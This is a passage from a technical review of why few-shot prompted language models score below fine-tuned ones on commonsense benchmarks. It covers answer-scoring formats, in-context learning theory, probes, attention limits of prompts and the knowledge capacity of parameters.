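A further experiment shows how heavily candidate scoring depends on how the text is written. The researchers put random capital letters in the options of three other tests, which made the options less probable as text without changing their meaning. This lowered Codex's accuracy by an average of 12.4 points with candidate scoring and 1.3 points when the model answered with an option's letter.

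### How far evaluation choices move a score

Li and colleagues measured the effect of such choices on one model, the Gopher relative with about 7 billion parameters. They compared the three scoring formulas and scored either the answer alone or the question and answer together. They also varied the prompt, for instance by marking where the question and answer begin or by turning the question into the start of a statement. The last column of the table shows how far the best setting still fell short of UNICORN. For WinoGrande, the column uses UNICORN's accuracy of 91.3% after training on the full training set, not its leaderboard score of 86.6%, which combines results from training sets of several sizes.

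| Test | Worst setting | Best setting | Difference | Distance from UNICORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 50.8 | 70.5 | 19.7 | 23.4 |
| PIQA | 62.5 | 78.7 | 16.2 | 11.4 |
| Social IQa | 43.9 | 48.5 | 4.6 | 34.7 |
| WinoGrande | 59.7 | 62.0 | 2.3 | 29.3 |

The scoring formula made the most difference overall, and turning questions into statements mattered most on Social IQa. With the worst setting, the model scored no higher on HellaSwag than the answer-only baseline of 50.4%. A researcher who used that setting would have concluded that reading the scene didn't help the model.

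The differences are lower bounds because Li and colleagues varied one choice at a time and never tried combinations. They also didn't test letter answering, which explains why Social IQa looks so stable here even though Codex gained 12.5 points on it by answering with letters. The WinoGrande range may also be too narrow. In the paper's main results, a model of this size scores 64.6%, which is higher than the best setting in the sweep. Including that score would widen the range to about five points, which is still small compared with the gap of more than 25 points to UNICORN.

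Newer models usually write an answer, and the evaluator then has to find the chosen option in the text, which introduces further errors. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) reports that strict format instructions make the answer easier to extract, but that letting the model write freely improves its reasoning. According to Sood and Savelka, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues also found that common extraction methods disagree with human readers, especially when a model gives an explanation before naming a letter.

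A tokenizer can treat the space after "Answer:" and the letter B that follows as one token or two, and a model may give the two versions of B different probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense (2025) found that this choice alone changed accuracy by up to 11% and altered the ranking of models, as Sood and Savelka report. Differences of a few points between prompted models may therefore come from the evaluation program, even when each model answers thousands of questions.

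### What the tuned models learned

Fine-tuning may do more than teach a model how to answer. Sood and Savelka's study helps test this because they trained the same Qwen3 models in three ways, with a classification head, with answer letters, and on the text of only the right answers. They tested each version in the form it was trained for, using length-corrected candidate scoring for the version trained on answer text.

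| Test | Parameters | Classification head | Letters | Right answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.6 billion | 81.0 | 78.5 | 53.0 |
| | 1.7 billion | 90.8 | 89.3 | 66.8 |
| | 8 billion | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.2 |
| WinoGrande | 0.6 billion | 70.8 | 67.8 | 57.6 |
| | 1.7 billion | 78.2 | 77.5 | 65.5 |
| | 8 billion | 89.5 | 89.3 | 72.2 |
| PIQA | 0.6 billion | 77.8 | 74.7 | 71.9 |
| | 1.7 billion | 85.0 | 82.6 | 77.5 |
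| | 8 billion | 91.2 | 92.1 | 82.1 |

The classification head does not use letters, so its lead over letter training is a rough measure of the accuracy still lost to symbol binding after tuning. The lead is about three points for the smallest model, and there is no reliable difference at 8 billion parameters. Training evidently fixes most of the problem, since the smallest model scored at chance with letters on all three tests before tuning.

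Training on right answers alone left the 1.7-billion-parameter model 24 points behind the classification head on HellaSwag and about 13 behind on WinoGrande. Sood and Savelka explain that this training doesn't teach the model to rank a plausible wrong answer below the right one. Gopher's few-shot prompts had the same limitation, since their solved examples showed each question with its right answer but not the wrong options.

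Models trained to answer in one format often scored lower when tested in another. When Sood and Savelka switched the 1.7-billion-parameter model from its classification head to candidate scoring, its score fell from 90.8% to 59.2% on HellaSwag and from 85.0% to 70.2% on PIQA. The 8-billion-parameter model trained to answer with a letter fell from 89.3% to 69.9% on WinoGrande. Part of the drop for the classification-head model is unsurprising, because its training changed the model's activations without any check that they still predicted text well.

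Their appendix allows a more informative comparison, between each model's candidate scores before and after tuning. All the figures below use the log-probability of the whole text, with no correction for length.

| Test | Parameters | Before tuning | After letter training | After classification-head training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.6 billion | 36.3 | 36.5 | 36.4 |
| | 1.7 billion | 44.6 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
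| | 8 billion | 55.2 | 55.5 | 54.1 |
| WinoGrande | 0.6 billion | 56.0 | 57.6 | 62.4 |
| | 1.7 billion | 57.1 | 63.4 | 67.0 |
| | 8 billion | 65.4 | 69.8 | 73.9 |

On HellaSwag, neither kind of training improved the model's candidate scores. Letter training raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy when answering by letter from 59.4% to 89.3%, but the model hardly improved at giving the right ending the highest probability. It had learned to choose between endings in that format. This could be because tuning mainly taught the model to use what it already knew, or because the model learned to spot signs of machine-written endings.

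On WinoGrande, by contrast, training with a classification head raised candidate scores by 6 to 10 points, although that training involved no text prediction. The models came to assign a higher probability to the right version of a sentence, so they must have learned something beyond an answer format. They may have learned to use everyday knowledge better, or they may have learned a regularity in how people wrote the sentences.

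### How much of the gap this explains

The effect of the scoring method varies by test. For Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters on HellaSwag, the gap is 15.5 points if the untuned model answers by letter and 40.4 if the experimenter compares raw log-probabilities. Older and smaller models can lose just as much when they answer by letter, because they handle letters badly. On Social IQa, answering by letter removed 12.5 of the roughly 21 points between Codex and UNICORN, and on CommonsenseQA it left little of the gap. A large gap on any of these tests is hard to interpret unless the researchers tried several ways of reading the answer and kept the best.

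This explanation works less well for WinoGrande. Changing the method changed the score by 2 to 5 points for the Gopher relative, 3.4 for Codex and 4.4 for the largest Qwen3 model, but gaps of about 16 to 29 points remained. An untried method might recover more, since failing to extract an answer doesn't prove the model lacks it. But the format lowered scores only slightly for three quite different models, and tuning improved the kind of sentence predictions they make even without training for that task, so most of the gap needs another explanation.

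## What a model can learn from examples in its prompt

A second explanation for the gap is that solved examples in a prompt change a model's computation less than training does. If so, a prompted model will fall behind a fine-tuned one even when it answers in the format that suits it best.

### Examples with wrong answers

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested what models learn from solved examples. They gave GPT-3 and several smaller models prompts with 16 examples, then replaced each right answer with one drawn at random from the possible answers. A model that worked out the task from the pairing of questions and answers should have done much worse, but accuracy fell by only 0 to 5 points, with an average of 2.6 on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks.

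Prompts with random answers still did better than prompts with no examples. Min and colleagues traced this benefit to the list of possible labels, the kind of text in the questions and the layout of the prompt. If that holds for commonsense tests, it would help explain why 64 examples added so little to most of Gopher's scores.

Later work found limits to this result. Random answers carry no consistent signal, so a model loses little by ignoring them. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels instead, so that every good review in the prompt was marked "negative". Small models mostly still gave the true label. The largest ones, including PaLM with 540 billion parameters, tended to follow the reversed labels and so scored below chance. Larger models were also better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo"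 and "bar".

*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) examines models' probabilities as well as their accuracy. The labels in the prompt nearly always affected the predictions, even where accuracy hardly changed. The models could also learn to tell which of two people had written a private message, a task they can't have seen in pretraining. But when the labels contradicted what the models had learned in pretraining, the models never followed them completely, even with many examples. Correct answers in a prompt therefore matter, more so for large models, but they cannot fully override what a model learned in pretraining.

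### Recognising a task and learning one

These experiments mix two processes. A model may use the examples to recognise which familiar task is wanted, or to learn a new rule. Random answers do little harm to recognition, because the questions and layout still show the type of task, but they make it impossible to learn a new rule.

Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) gave a mathematical account of recognition in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Documents usually keep to one subject and style, so a model that predicts text well has to infer from the opening what kind of document it is reading. On this account, a few-shot prompt sets off the same inference. Write $E$ for the solved examples, $x$ for the new question and $\theta$ for a task the model may have met in pretraining. The probability of an answer $y$ is then

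$$P(y \mid E, x) = \sum_{\theta} P(y \mid x, \theta)\, P(\theta \mid E, x).$$

The model answers as each known task would require and weights those answers by how likely each task is, given the prompt. The weights come from Bayes' rule. Leaving aside what the new question itself reveals,

$$P(\theta \mid E) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{i} P(x_i, y_i \mid \theta).$$

Suppose a prompt lists countries, and the model initially gives a 20% probability to the task "name the capital" and 80% to other tasks, such as naming the currency. The example "Japan: Tokyo" has a probability of 0.9 under the first task and 0.01 under the others (these figures are invented). After that example, the probability of the capital task is $0.18/(0.18+0.008)$, or 96%. A second such example raises it to 99.95%, and further examples barely change it.

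The formula also implies that a task with a prior probability of zero stays at zero, whatever the examples show. Xie and colleagues trained small models on artificial text and found that prompting failed on tasks unlike those in the training text.

Examples in a commonsense prompt usually give the model little new to recognise about the task. A completed sentence about a trophy and a suitcase shows the model that it should pick the word that makes sense, which the sentence about the surgeons already suggests. The trophy example contains no information about how hospitals assign cases. If examples work mainly by helping the model recognise the task, they should help most when the question is worded oddly or the format is unclear. Gopher's larger gain on Social IQa fits this prediction.

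The Bayesian account also shows how a prompt can fail on a task that looks close to pretraining. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) considers a model pretrained on sequences of coin flips, where each sequence comes from a coin with a bias chosen uniformly at random. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, the best prediction that the next flip is heads is

$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{h+1}{n+2}.$$

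The new task uses only two coins, and each sequence comes from one or the other. Say one lands heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. A prompt is a set of extra flips before the sequence begins. The table gives the probability that the next flip is heads, assuming both coins are equally likely.

| Predictor | After one head | After ten heads | After one tail | After ten tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
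| Best possible for the two coins | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Pretrained model, no prompt | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Prompt of two heads and two tails | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| Prompt of eight heads and four tails | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.38 |

Without a prompt, the model's predictions start well but become too confident. A short balanced prompt corrects the later predictions but worsens the earlier ones. A prompt of eight heads and four tails brings the predictions close to the ideal after heads but leaves them far off after tails. No choice of prompt flips gets all four predictions right, because extra flips can only shift the predictions towards a single bias, while the task requires accounting for two possible biases. Soft prompts, which use freely adjustable vectors in place of real tokens, improved the predictions but didn't overcome this limit. Fine-tuning is more flexible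 because it can change how the model updates its predictions.

Large models nevertheless seem to learn some things from a prompt that pretraining can't have taught them. In *Universal In-context Approximation*, a doctoral thesis on what prompts can achieve, Petrov (2025) describes tests on Kalamang, a language with a single published grammar book. With parts of the book in the prompt, large commercial models came close to human performance at translating it. Later work found that the models had learned from the pairs of translated sentences and made little effective use of the grammar explanations. Solved examples can therefore teach a model something new, at least when the prompt contains the facts it is missing, but a few-shot prompt for WinoGrande doesn't contain those facts.

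### Splitting the gap with a probe

*TART* (Bhatia, Narayan and colleagues, 2023) examines where in the model the gap arises by dividing a prompted model's work into two parts. The model has to compute a useful representation of each text, meaning a vector of internal activations, and use the solved examples to determine which representations go with which label.

To separate these, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's representations as input and leaves the model unchanged. If $P$ is the prompted accuracy, $L$ the probe's accuracy and $F$ the fine-tuned accuracy, then

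$$F - P = \underbrace{(F - L)}_{\text{representation}} + \underbrace{(L - P)}_{\text{use of the representation}}.$$

Suppose a prompted model scores 60%, a probe trained on the same model's representations scores 75%, and the fine-tuned model scores 80%. Of the 20-point gap between prompting and fine-tuning, 5 points come from representations that are not good enough, since even the trained probe couldn't recover them. The other 15 come from the prompted model's failure to use information its representations already held.

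Bhatia and colleagues applied this to three small models (125 to 560 million parameters) on six tasks, using the same examples for prompting and training. Across the models and numbers of examples they tried, the second part accounted for at most 79% of the gap, and typically less.

They then built a tool to supply the missing ability, a separate transformer with 22 million parameters. It was trained only on artificial problems in which a random rule assigns one of two labels to random points, so its training included no language and no examples from the task in question. At test time, it receives each solved example's label and the language model's representation of that example, compressed to 16 numbers, and predicts the label of a new text. Over 14 tasks, adding this module beat few-shot prompting by an average of 18.4 points and came within 3.1 points of full fine-tuning. The gap to fine-tuning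 shrank from 7.5 points with a language model of 125 million parameters to 2.2 with one of 6 billion.

This is good evidence that the small models made poor use of what they had computed. It is much less clear whether the same is true for commonsense reasoning, because all 14 tasks involved choosing one of two labels for a text, such as whether a message is spam or whether a news story is about a given topic. *TART* reports detailed results for GPT-Neo, the 125-million-parameter model, with 18 examples. These include results for a small network trained on top of the frozen model, which can serve as a substitute for the probe.

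| Task | Prompted | Head on frozen model | Fully tuned | Use of representation | Representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, one topic against the rest | 55.2 | 82.4 | 72.4 | 27.2 | −10.0 |
| DBPedia, one category against the rest | 61.1 | 83.7 | 80.2 | 22.6 | −3.5 |
| SMS Spam | 73.6 | 88.6 | 92.5 | 15.0 | 3.9 |
| YouTube comments | 65.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 5.7 | 11.8 |
| SST, film reviews | 54.2 | 54.7 | 71.5 | 0.5 | 16.8 |
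| Rotten Tomatoes, film reviews | 55.0 | 52.4 | 68.9 | −2.6 | 16.5 |
| Average | 60.8 | 72.2 | 78.1 | 11.4 | 5.9 |

On average, about two thirds of the gap between few-shot prompting and fine-tuning comes from how the model uses its representation, but two tasks showed opposite patterns. For sorting by topic, the frozen model's representation already contained everything needed, and training all the weights on 18 examples did worse than training only the head. For film reviews, training a head on the frozen model did no better than prompting, and nearly all of the gap came from the representation itself.

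Topic is often clear from individual words, while judging a review depends more on how the words combine. A WinoGrande question is like the reviews, since changing a single word can reverse the answer. Its gap might therefore split more like those at the bottom of the table than those at the top, at least for a model this small. Larger models compute richer representations, which would shift more of the gap back to how the model uses them.

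Some of the loss counted as poor use in the split may also come from a preference for one label. In the same set-up, Pythia, a model with 160 million parameters, scored exactly 50.0% on one of the news topics with all five sets of examples, which is the score a model would get by always giving the same answer. Calibration, which Zhao and colleagues used to correct such preferences in GPT-3, might have recovered part of the loss without a probe or an extra module.

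A probe is also trained on labels, so it may learn part of the task by itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested this by applying several kinds of probe to a GPT-2 with random weights, and so no learned knowledge. A trained prefix still scored well above chance, apparently by learning which label was most common, and ordinary classifiers scored even higher. This weakens the claim that a probe's whole score reflects knowledge in the model. It matters less for the comparison with prompting, because the prompt contained the same labelled examples and the prompted model could have learned the most common label too.

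Bhatia and colleagues call the second part of the gap "reasoning", by which they mean fitting a classifier to a set of vectors. This is far narrower than commonsense reasoning, such as working out why the weaker surgeon gets the easier cases.

Splitting the gap between prompting and fine-tuning on a commonsense test would require $L$, the accuracy of a probe on a frozen model. Sood and Savelka trained a classification head together with LoRA matrices that changed the underlying model, so its accuracy can't serve as $L$. For their largest model on WinoGrande, prompting accuracy $P$ is 65.4 and fine-tuned accuracy $F$ is 89.5, but $L$ is unknown. Researchers could measure it by training the same head on the same questions with the rest of the model frozen.

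### What a prompt can do to attention

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, derived a limit on prompting from the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. In each attention layer of a transformer, every token draws information from the others. Let $x_i$ be the vector for token $i$. The share of its attention that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

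$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(x_i^{\top} H x_j)}{\sum_{r=1}^{p} \exp(x_i^{\top} H x_r)},$$

where $p$ is the number of tokens and $H$ is a matrix of weights that pretraining has fixed (a constant scaling factor is left out here). The layer's output for token $i$ is the average of what the other tokens offer, weighted by these shares:

$$t_i = \sum_{j=1}^{p} A_{ij} W_V x_j,$$

where $W_V$ is a second weight matrix.

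Now put one prompt token with vector $s$ in front of the question. It adds a term to the denominator and leaves every numerator as it was. If $\alpha_i$ is the share of attention that the prompt token takes, the shares within the question become

$$A'_{ij} = (1 - \alpha_i)\, A_{ij}.$$

All of them shrink by the same factor. Suppose a token in the surgeon question gives 50% of its attention to "surgeon", 30% to "Sarah" and 20% to "Maria". If the prompt takes 40%, the shares fall to 30%, 18% and 12%, and "surgeon" still gets two and a half times as much as "Maria". No choice of $s$ can change that ratio. Substituting the new shares into the output gives

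$$t'_i = \alpha_i W_V s + (1 - \alpha_i)\, t_i.$$

The prompt shifts the old output towards the vector $W_V s$, which is the same for every question. The question affects only the size of the shift. Fine-tuning has neither restriction, because it can change $H$, and so redistribute attention within the question, and it can also change $W_V$.

A prompt adds one such vector for each of its tokens, and the mix of these vectors can vary with the question because different questions may attend to different parts of the prompt. The ratios of attention among the question's own tokens still stay fixed.

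Petrov and colleagues tested prefix-tuning, which learns the best prompt vectors for every layer, on tiny transformers. Prefix-tuning can reproduce any written prompt, so a written prompt can't achieve anything that prefix-tuning can't. A model with one attention layer learned to sort ten digits in ascending order and got 91% of the sequences fully right. Fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy. With a learned one-vector prefix instead of fine-tuning, it scored 0% on descending order because it kept attending to the smallest digits first.

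A learned prefix worked better when the model already had the skill. Another model, pretrained to sort digits in ascending or descending order or to add one or two to every digit, got each task right about a quarter of the time because nothing indicated which one was wanted. A learned prefix raised accuracy on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%. With a prefix, a deeper model trained on the same four tasks could also perform a combination it had never seen, sorting the digits and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. On a new task that required counting how often each digit occurs, accuracy with a prefix reached only 1%.

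The number of trainable parameters doesn't explain this failure. In another experiment in Petrov's thesis, LoRA learned the counting task with 92% accuracy, while a prefix with the same number of parameters scored 0%. LoRA changed only the parts of the network that process each token separately, so a small change to the weights outside the attention layers was enough to learn the task.

The derivation covers a single layer, and real models have dozens. The vector that a prompt adds in one layer becomes part of the input to the next, where it can shift attention. Petrov and colleagues analyzed this effect for two simplified layers. A prompt can make a given token attract more or less attention in the second layer, but it can only scale down the part of the attention score that depends on two tokens jointly, whereas fine-tuning can change that part in other ways.

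A more abstract result supports the same conclusion. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that a one-layer transformer with fixed weights can't memorise certain pairs of examples that share a token, even with extra trainable prompt vectors.

It is still unclear whether a model needs new attention patterns to solve WinoGrande or only needs to rely more on existing ones. A large pretrained model was trained on many sentences in which the right pronoun or name depends on the situation, so it probably has most of the patterns it needs. If so, the toy results suggest that prompting could do well, but they don't show how well, because nobody knows which skills such a model lacks.

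### Any function, in a suitable model

*Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), a follow-up by the same three researchers, shows that a single attention layer with suitable weights can approximate any continuous function given the right prefix. Petrov had set out to prove nearly the opposite, that the limit described above puts some tasks beyond any prompt.

The proof treats the prompt as a table of stored answers. Each prompt vector holds a location $p_k$ in the space of possible inputs and the value $f(p_k)$ that the desired function has there. A new input $x$ attends most to the locations closest to it, so the output is an average of nearby stored values:

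$$f(x) \approx \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(\lambda\, x^{\top} p_k)\, f(p_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(\lambda\, x^{\top} p_k)}.$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to the closest entries, and a larger $N$ fills the table more densely. All the inputs and locations must have length one, so that a larger product $x^{\top}p_k$ always means a closer match. The two results don't conflict, because the answer comes from the input's attention to the prompt and doesn't require any change in the input's attention to itself.

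The proof guarantees success only with a very long prompt. For a permitted error $\varepsilon$ and inputs of dimension $m$, the guaranteed prompt length grows as $\varepsilon^{-(10+14m+4m^2)}$, while the number of parameters in a trained network typically grows as $\varepsilon^{-m}$. With $m = 8$, the smallest value the theorem covers, halving the error multiplies the number of parameters by $2^8$, or 256, and the guaranteed prompt length by $2^{378}$, a number with 114 digits. This length is an upper bound on what is needed, and Petrov notes that a better proof might lower it.

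Other results generalize this point. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that one transformer of fixed size can compute any computable function if it receives the right prompt. In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) show that even without pretraining, a one-layer network with random weights can approximate a broad class of smooth functions when given suitable soft prompts. Their construction also uses the prompt as a set of points to average over, and it matches the best possible rates for estimating such functions. It requires some combination of longer prompts, larger prompt vectors and a wider network.

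If a random network can be prompted to do almost anything, the existence of a good prompt is little evidence of what a language model has learned. These proofs assume that the weights or the prompt vectors can be chosen freely. Someone writing a few-shot prompt for GPT-3 can choose neither, and usually copies solved questions from the training set. Petrov thinks the weights his proof requires are unlikely to arise from training on real text. His thesis also softens the earlier claim that a prefix "cannot" learn tasks that need new attention patterns, saying instead that it "may not".

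Together, the 2023 and 2024 results imply that prompting has no absolute ceiling but in practice can work in only two ways. The prompt can select or combine skills the model already has, or it can store answers to questions close to the new one. Storing answers helps little on a broad commonsense test, because a few dozen sentences about trophies, alarm clocks and school runs include nothing close to the question about the surgeons. Prompting should therefore do about as well as the skills and facts from pretraining allow, while fine-tuning can also improve the skills.

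### How efficiently prompts use their examples

A model that can learn a task from its prompt may still need more examples than an ideal learner would. *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning* (2025) compares prompted transformers with the Bayes optimal estimator, which makes the best possible use of each example. With few examples and a modest accuracy target, the transformers needed hardly more than the estimator did. For high targets, they often needed 1.5 times as many, which would mean about 60 examples where the estimator needs 40.

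A factor of 1.5 is too small to explain gaps of 16 points or more on WinoGrande, unless each extra example raises accuracy a lot. The study also found a sign that in-context learning may not be a consistent estimator, meaning one that approaches the right answer as its data grow. This would be a more serious problem, because a prompted model could stop improving below the best achievable accuracy, however many examples its prompt can hold.

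## How much world knowledge the parameters hold

A few solved examples supply almost no facts about the world, so a prompted model has to rely on parametric knowledge, the facts and regularities stored in its weights. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is why prompting did badly on STEPS, their recipe test. In their account, people can draw on their memory of cooking, but a language model's common sense is only "implicitly encoded in its trainable parameters", which makes it harder to reason with. None of their experiments tests this explanation.

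The explanation could mean three things. A model that picks Sarah in the surgeon question may never have learned that hospitals give hard cases to better surgeons, and only then does it need new facts. It may have learned this but fail to retrieve it when it processes the sentence. Or it may be able to state the rule when prompted but still fail to apply it.

### What people leave unwritten

Pretraining text might not contain all the evidence a model needs for commonsense questions, according to Li and colleagues, partly because people seldom write down what every reader already knows, such as that a wet dog leaves a wet floor. Researchers call this reporting bias, and usually credit a 2013 paper by Gordon and Van Durme.

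One result from ChatGPT fits this account. In *ChatGPT is a Knowledgeable but Inexperienced Solver*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2023) asked it to explain pieces of everyday knowledge and checked the explanations by hand. They found that 95.8% of the explanations were correct for questions from the science test ARC, but only 54.9% for Social IQa. They point out that textbooks state scientific facts, while few texts mention that the person who receives help should say thank you. However, they checked only about 70 explanations per test and did not measure how often such facts appear in the training data.

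Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted how often terms appear in pretraining data, but for arithmetic rather than common sense. They tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model whose pretraining data is public. With two solved examples in the prompt, its multiplication accuracy was 78 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of numbers than for the rarest tenth. Common numbers also tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply, so frequency may not explain the whole difference.

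More solved examples mostly helped with numbers the model had seen often. In a harder version of the multiplication test, Razeghi and colleagues replaced the word "times" with a "#", so the model had to work out the operation from the examples. Going from 2 to 16 examples raised average accuracy from 3.1% to 11.0%, but widened the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers from 14 to 40 points.

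Pretraining text teaches some common sense despite reporting bias, which concerns what people state outright, because a model also learns from what texts imply. A novelist may never explain how hospitals assign cases, but may have a nervous junior doctor hand a difficult operation to a senior one. Gopher scored 20 points above its answer-only baseline on WinoGrande, which suggests that it had learned some of the necessary knowledge from ordinary text.

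### How many facts fit

Petroni and colleagues showed in 2019 that a pretrained language model can store facts, and Roberts and colleagues showed in 2020 that larger models can store more of them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the undisclosed sizes of models from the facts they can produce, traces this work up to recent estimates of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, though these estimates measure different things.

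Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many usable facts a model can store. They invented up to 20 million people and trained models from scratch on their biographies. Since they drew each person's details at random, they could calculate how much information a biography contains. A detail with $n$ equally likely values carries $\log_2 n$ bits. For the birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, that gives

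$$\log_2 67{,}200 + \log_2 200 + \log_2 300 + \log_2 100 + \log_2 263 \approx 47 \text{ bits}.$$

Well-trained models stored about 2 bits per parameter, so a model with 100 million parameters has room for roughly four million such people.

To reach that rate, each fact had to appear about 1,000 times in training. With 100 exposures, the model stored only 1 bit per parameter. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in seven tokens of junk for every useful one, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures, but only by a factor of 1.3 at 1,000. Knowledge that people rarely write down may therefore be hard to store even in a model with spare capacity.

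Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured raw storage instead. They trained models on strings of random tokens, which contain no facts or patterns, and calculated how much the trained model would help to compress each string. For a string of $S$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$,

$$\text{bits memorized} = S \log_2 V + \log_2 P(\text{string}),$$

where $P$ is the probability the trained model gives the string. Without the model, writing the string down takes $S\log_2 V$ bits. If the model has memorized it perfectly, $P$ is 1 and the second term is zero, so all of those bits count as memorized. As the researchers added more strings, the total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model can't necessarily answer questions with what it stores in this way.

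The figure also depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris and colleagues' approach with its own small transformers and random labels, and found about 0.78 bits per parameter.

We can compare these capacities with the text of WinoGrande's 40,398 training questions. Judging by the samples that Li and colleagues print, a question has about 120 characters, including its two options. The full set would then have about 4.8 million characters, or about 39 million bits at 8 bits per character. The table shows each capacity estimate for a model with 8 billion parameters.

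| What the models stored | Bits per parameter | Capacity at 8 billion parameters | WinoGrande training text as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 16 billion bits | 0.24% |
| Invented biographies, 100 exposures | 1 | 8 billion bits | 0.5% |
| Random token strings | 3.6 | 28.8 billion bits | 0.13% |
| Random labels | 0.78 | 6.2 billion bits | 0.6% |

On any of these estimates, WinoGrande's training text would take up less than one percent of the model's capacity, and even less if compressed. The figures for 8 billion parameters are extrapolated from much smaller models, but they would have to be more than a hundred times too high for the text not to fit. WinoGrande's training questions come to about one million tokens, while Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size pretrained on 15 trillion.

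A training set of 40,000 sentences is unlikely to teach a model broad knowledge about the world. But comparing the size of that set with the model's capacity doesn't show that the model already had the particular knowledge WinoGrande requires, because capacity is only an upper limit on what a model holds. The sentences could also have taught the model something narrower.

The same argument fails for STEPS. At 2 bits per parameter, GPT-2 Small can hold about 234 million bits, and its fine-tuning processed about 49 million tokens of recipes, or roughly 1.6 billion bits of uncompressed text. Much of that text was repetitive, but such a small model could still have learned a good deal about cooking from it.

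### What a few examples bring out

If a model already holds the knowledge, a few training examples should be enough to bring it out. Da, Le Bras and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Analyzing Commonsense Emergence in Few-shot Knowledge Models* with ATOMIC 2020, a collection of 1.33 million everyday facts. Each fact links a thing or event to a short phrase through one of 23 relations. For example, a nail is likely to be found in a wall, and someone who gets a call for an interview is probably qualified for the job.

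They fine-tuned the 11-billion-parameter T5 on three facts per relation, 69 in all, and had it complete facts about things and events that weren't in the training set. Human judges decided whether each completion was plausible. The table also shows results for models given three examples of the relevant relation in their prompt, and for models tuned on the full training set.

| Model | No examples | Three in the prompt | Tuned on three per relation | Tuned on full training set |
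|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 36.6 | 37.5 | 40.1 | 72.5 |
| GPT-3 | 39.9 | 71.7 | – | – |
| T5 (11 billion) | – | – | 75.7 | 86.4 |

The judges accepted 75.7% of the completions from the lightly tuned T5. Since 69 facts can't cover nails, job interviews and everything else in the test, Da and colleagues conclude that tuning taught the model to express knowledge it already had. They also found that tuning a smaller T5 changed its attention layers more than its feed-forward layers, where earlier research suggests that models store much of their factual knowledge.

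This is good evidence that T5 learned a lot of common sense in pretraining, but it doesn't explain why prompting lags behind. With three examples in its prompt, GPT-3 scored within four points of the lightly tuned T5, so prompting can give much the same access to what a model knows, at least in a model that large.

GPT-2 XL fits less well with the idea that fine-tuning teaches a model an interface to knowledge it already has. Three examples per relation helped it little, whether in the prompt or in training, while training on the full set added another 32 points. The smaller model either needed far more examples to learn the interface or learned some of the facts from the training set. Heavy tuning may therefore give models of this size new knowledge as well as access to what they already have.

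### Facts that a model stores but can't produce

Fine-tuning doesn't always enable a model to answer questions about facts it has memorized. In an earlier paper in their *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained a model on one biography for each of 100,000 invented people. It learned to reproduce the biographies almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the other half. It got only 9.7% of the answers right, mostly birth dates, which always came first in the biographies.

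Accuracy after tuning rose to 96.6% when the pretraining text included five versions of each biography, all with different wording and sentence order. Varying only the wording gave 41%, and shuffling the same sentences five times gave 70%.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes on the model's activations. With one biography per person, a probe on the activations just after a person's name could predict the employer only about 2% of the time. The information appeared only just before the employer's name in the text. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from preceding details such as the birth date and university, which are missing from a question that gives only the name. With varied biographies, probes could already predict every detail from the activations at the name.

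This problem probably affects everyday knowledge less than it affects facts such as a private person's employer. Texts about many different situations imply that heavy things are hard to lift, so the training data for that fact is more like the varied biographies than the single ones. But when a regularity appears mainly in one kind of text, such as the order of steps in recipes, a model may continue the pattern easily and still have trouble using it to answer a question.

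Fine-tuning is also a slow way to add facts. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues sorted factual questions by how well Google's PaLM 2-S could already answer them. They asked the model each question with 10 different sets of four solved examples, took 17 answers per set, and counted a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right. They then tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

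The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. It did best on the test questions when it had learned most of the known training facts and few of the unknown ones. Let $k$ be the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and $u$ the same share for unknown facts. Test accuracy, in percent, then roughly followed

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u.$$

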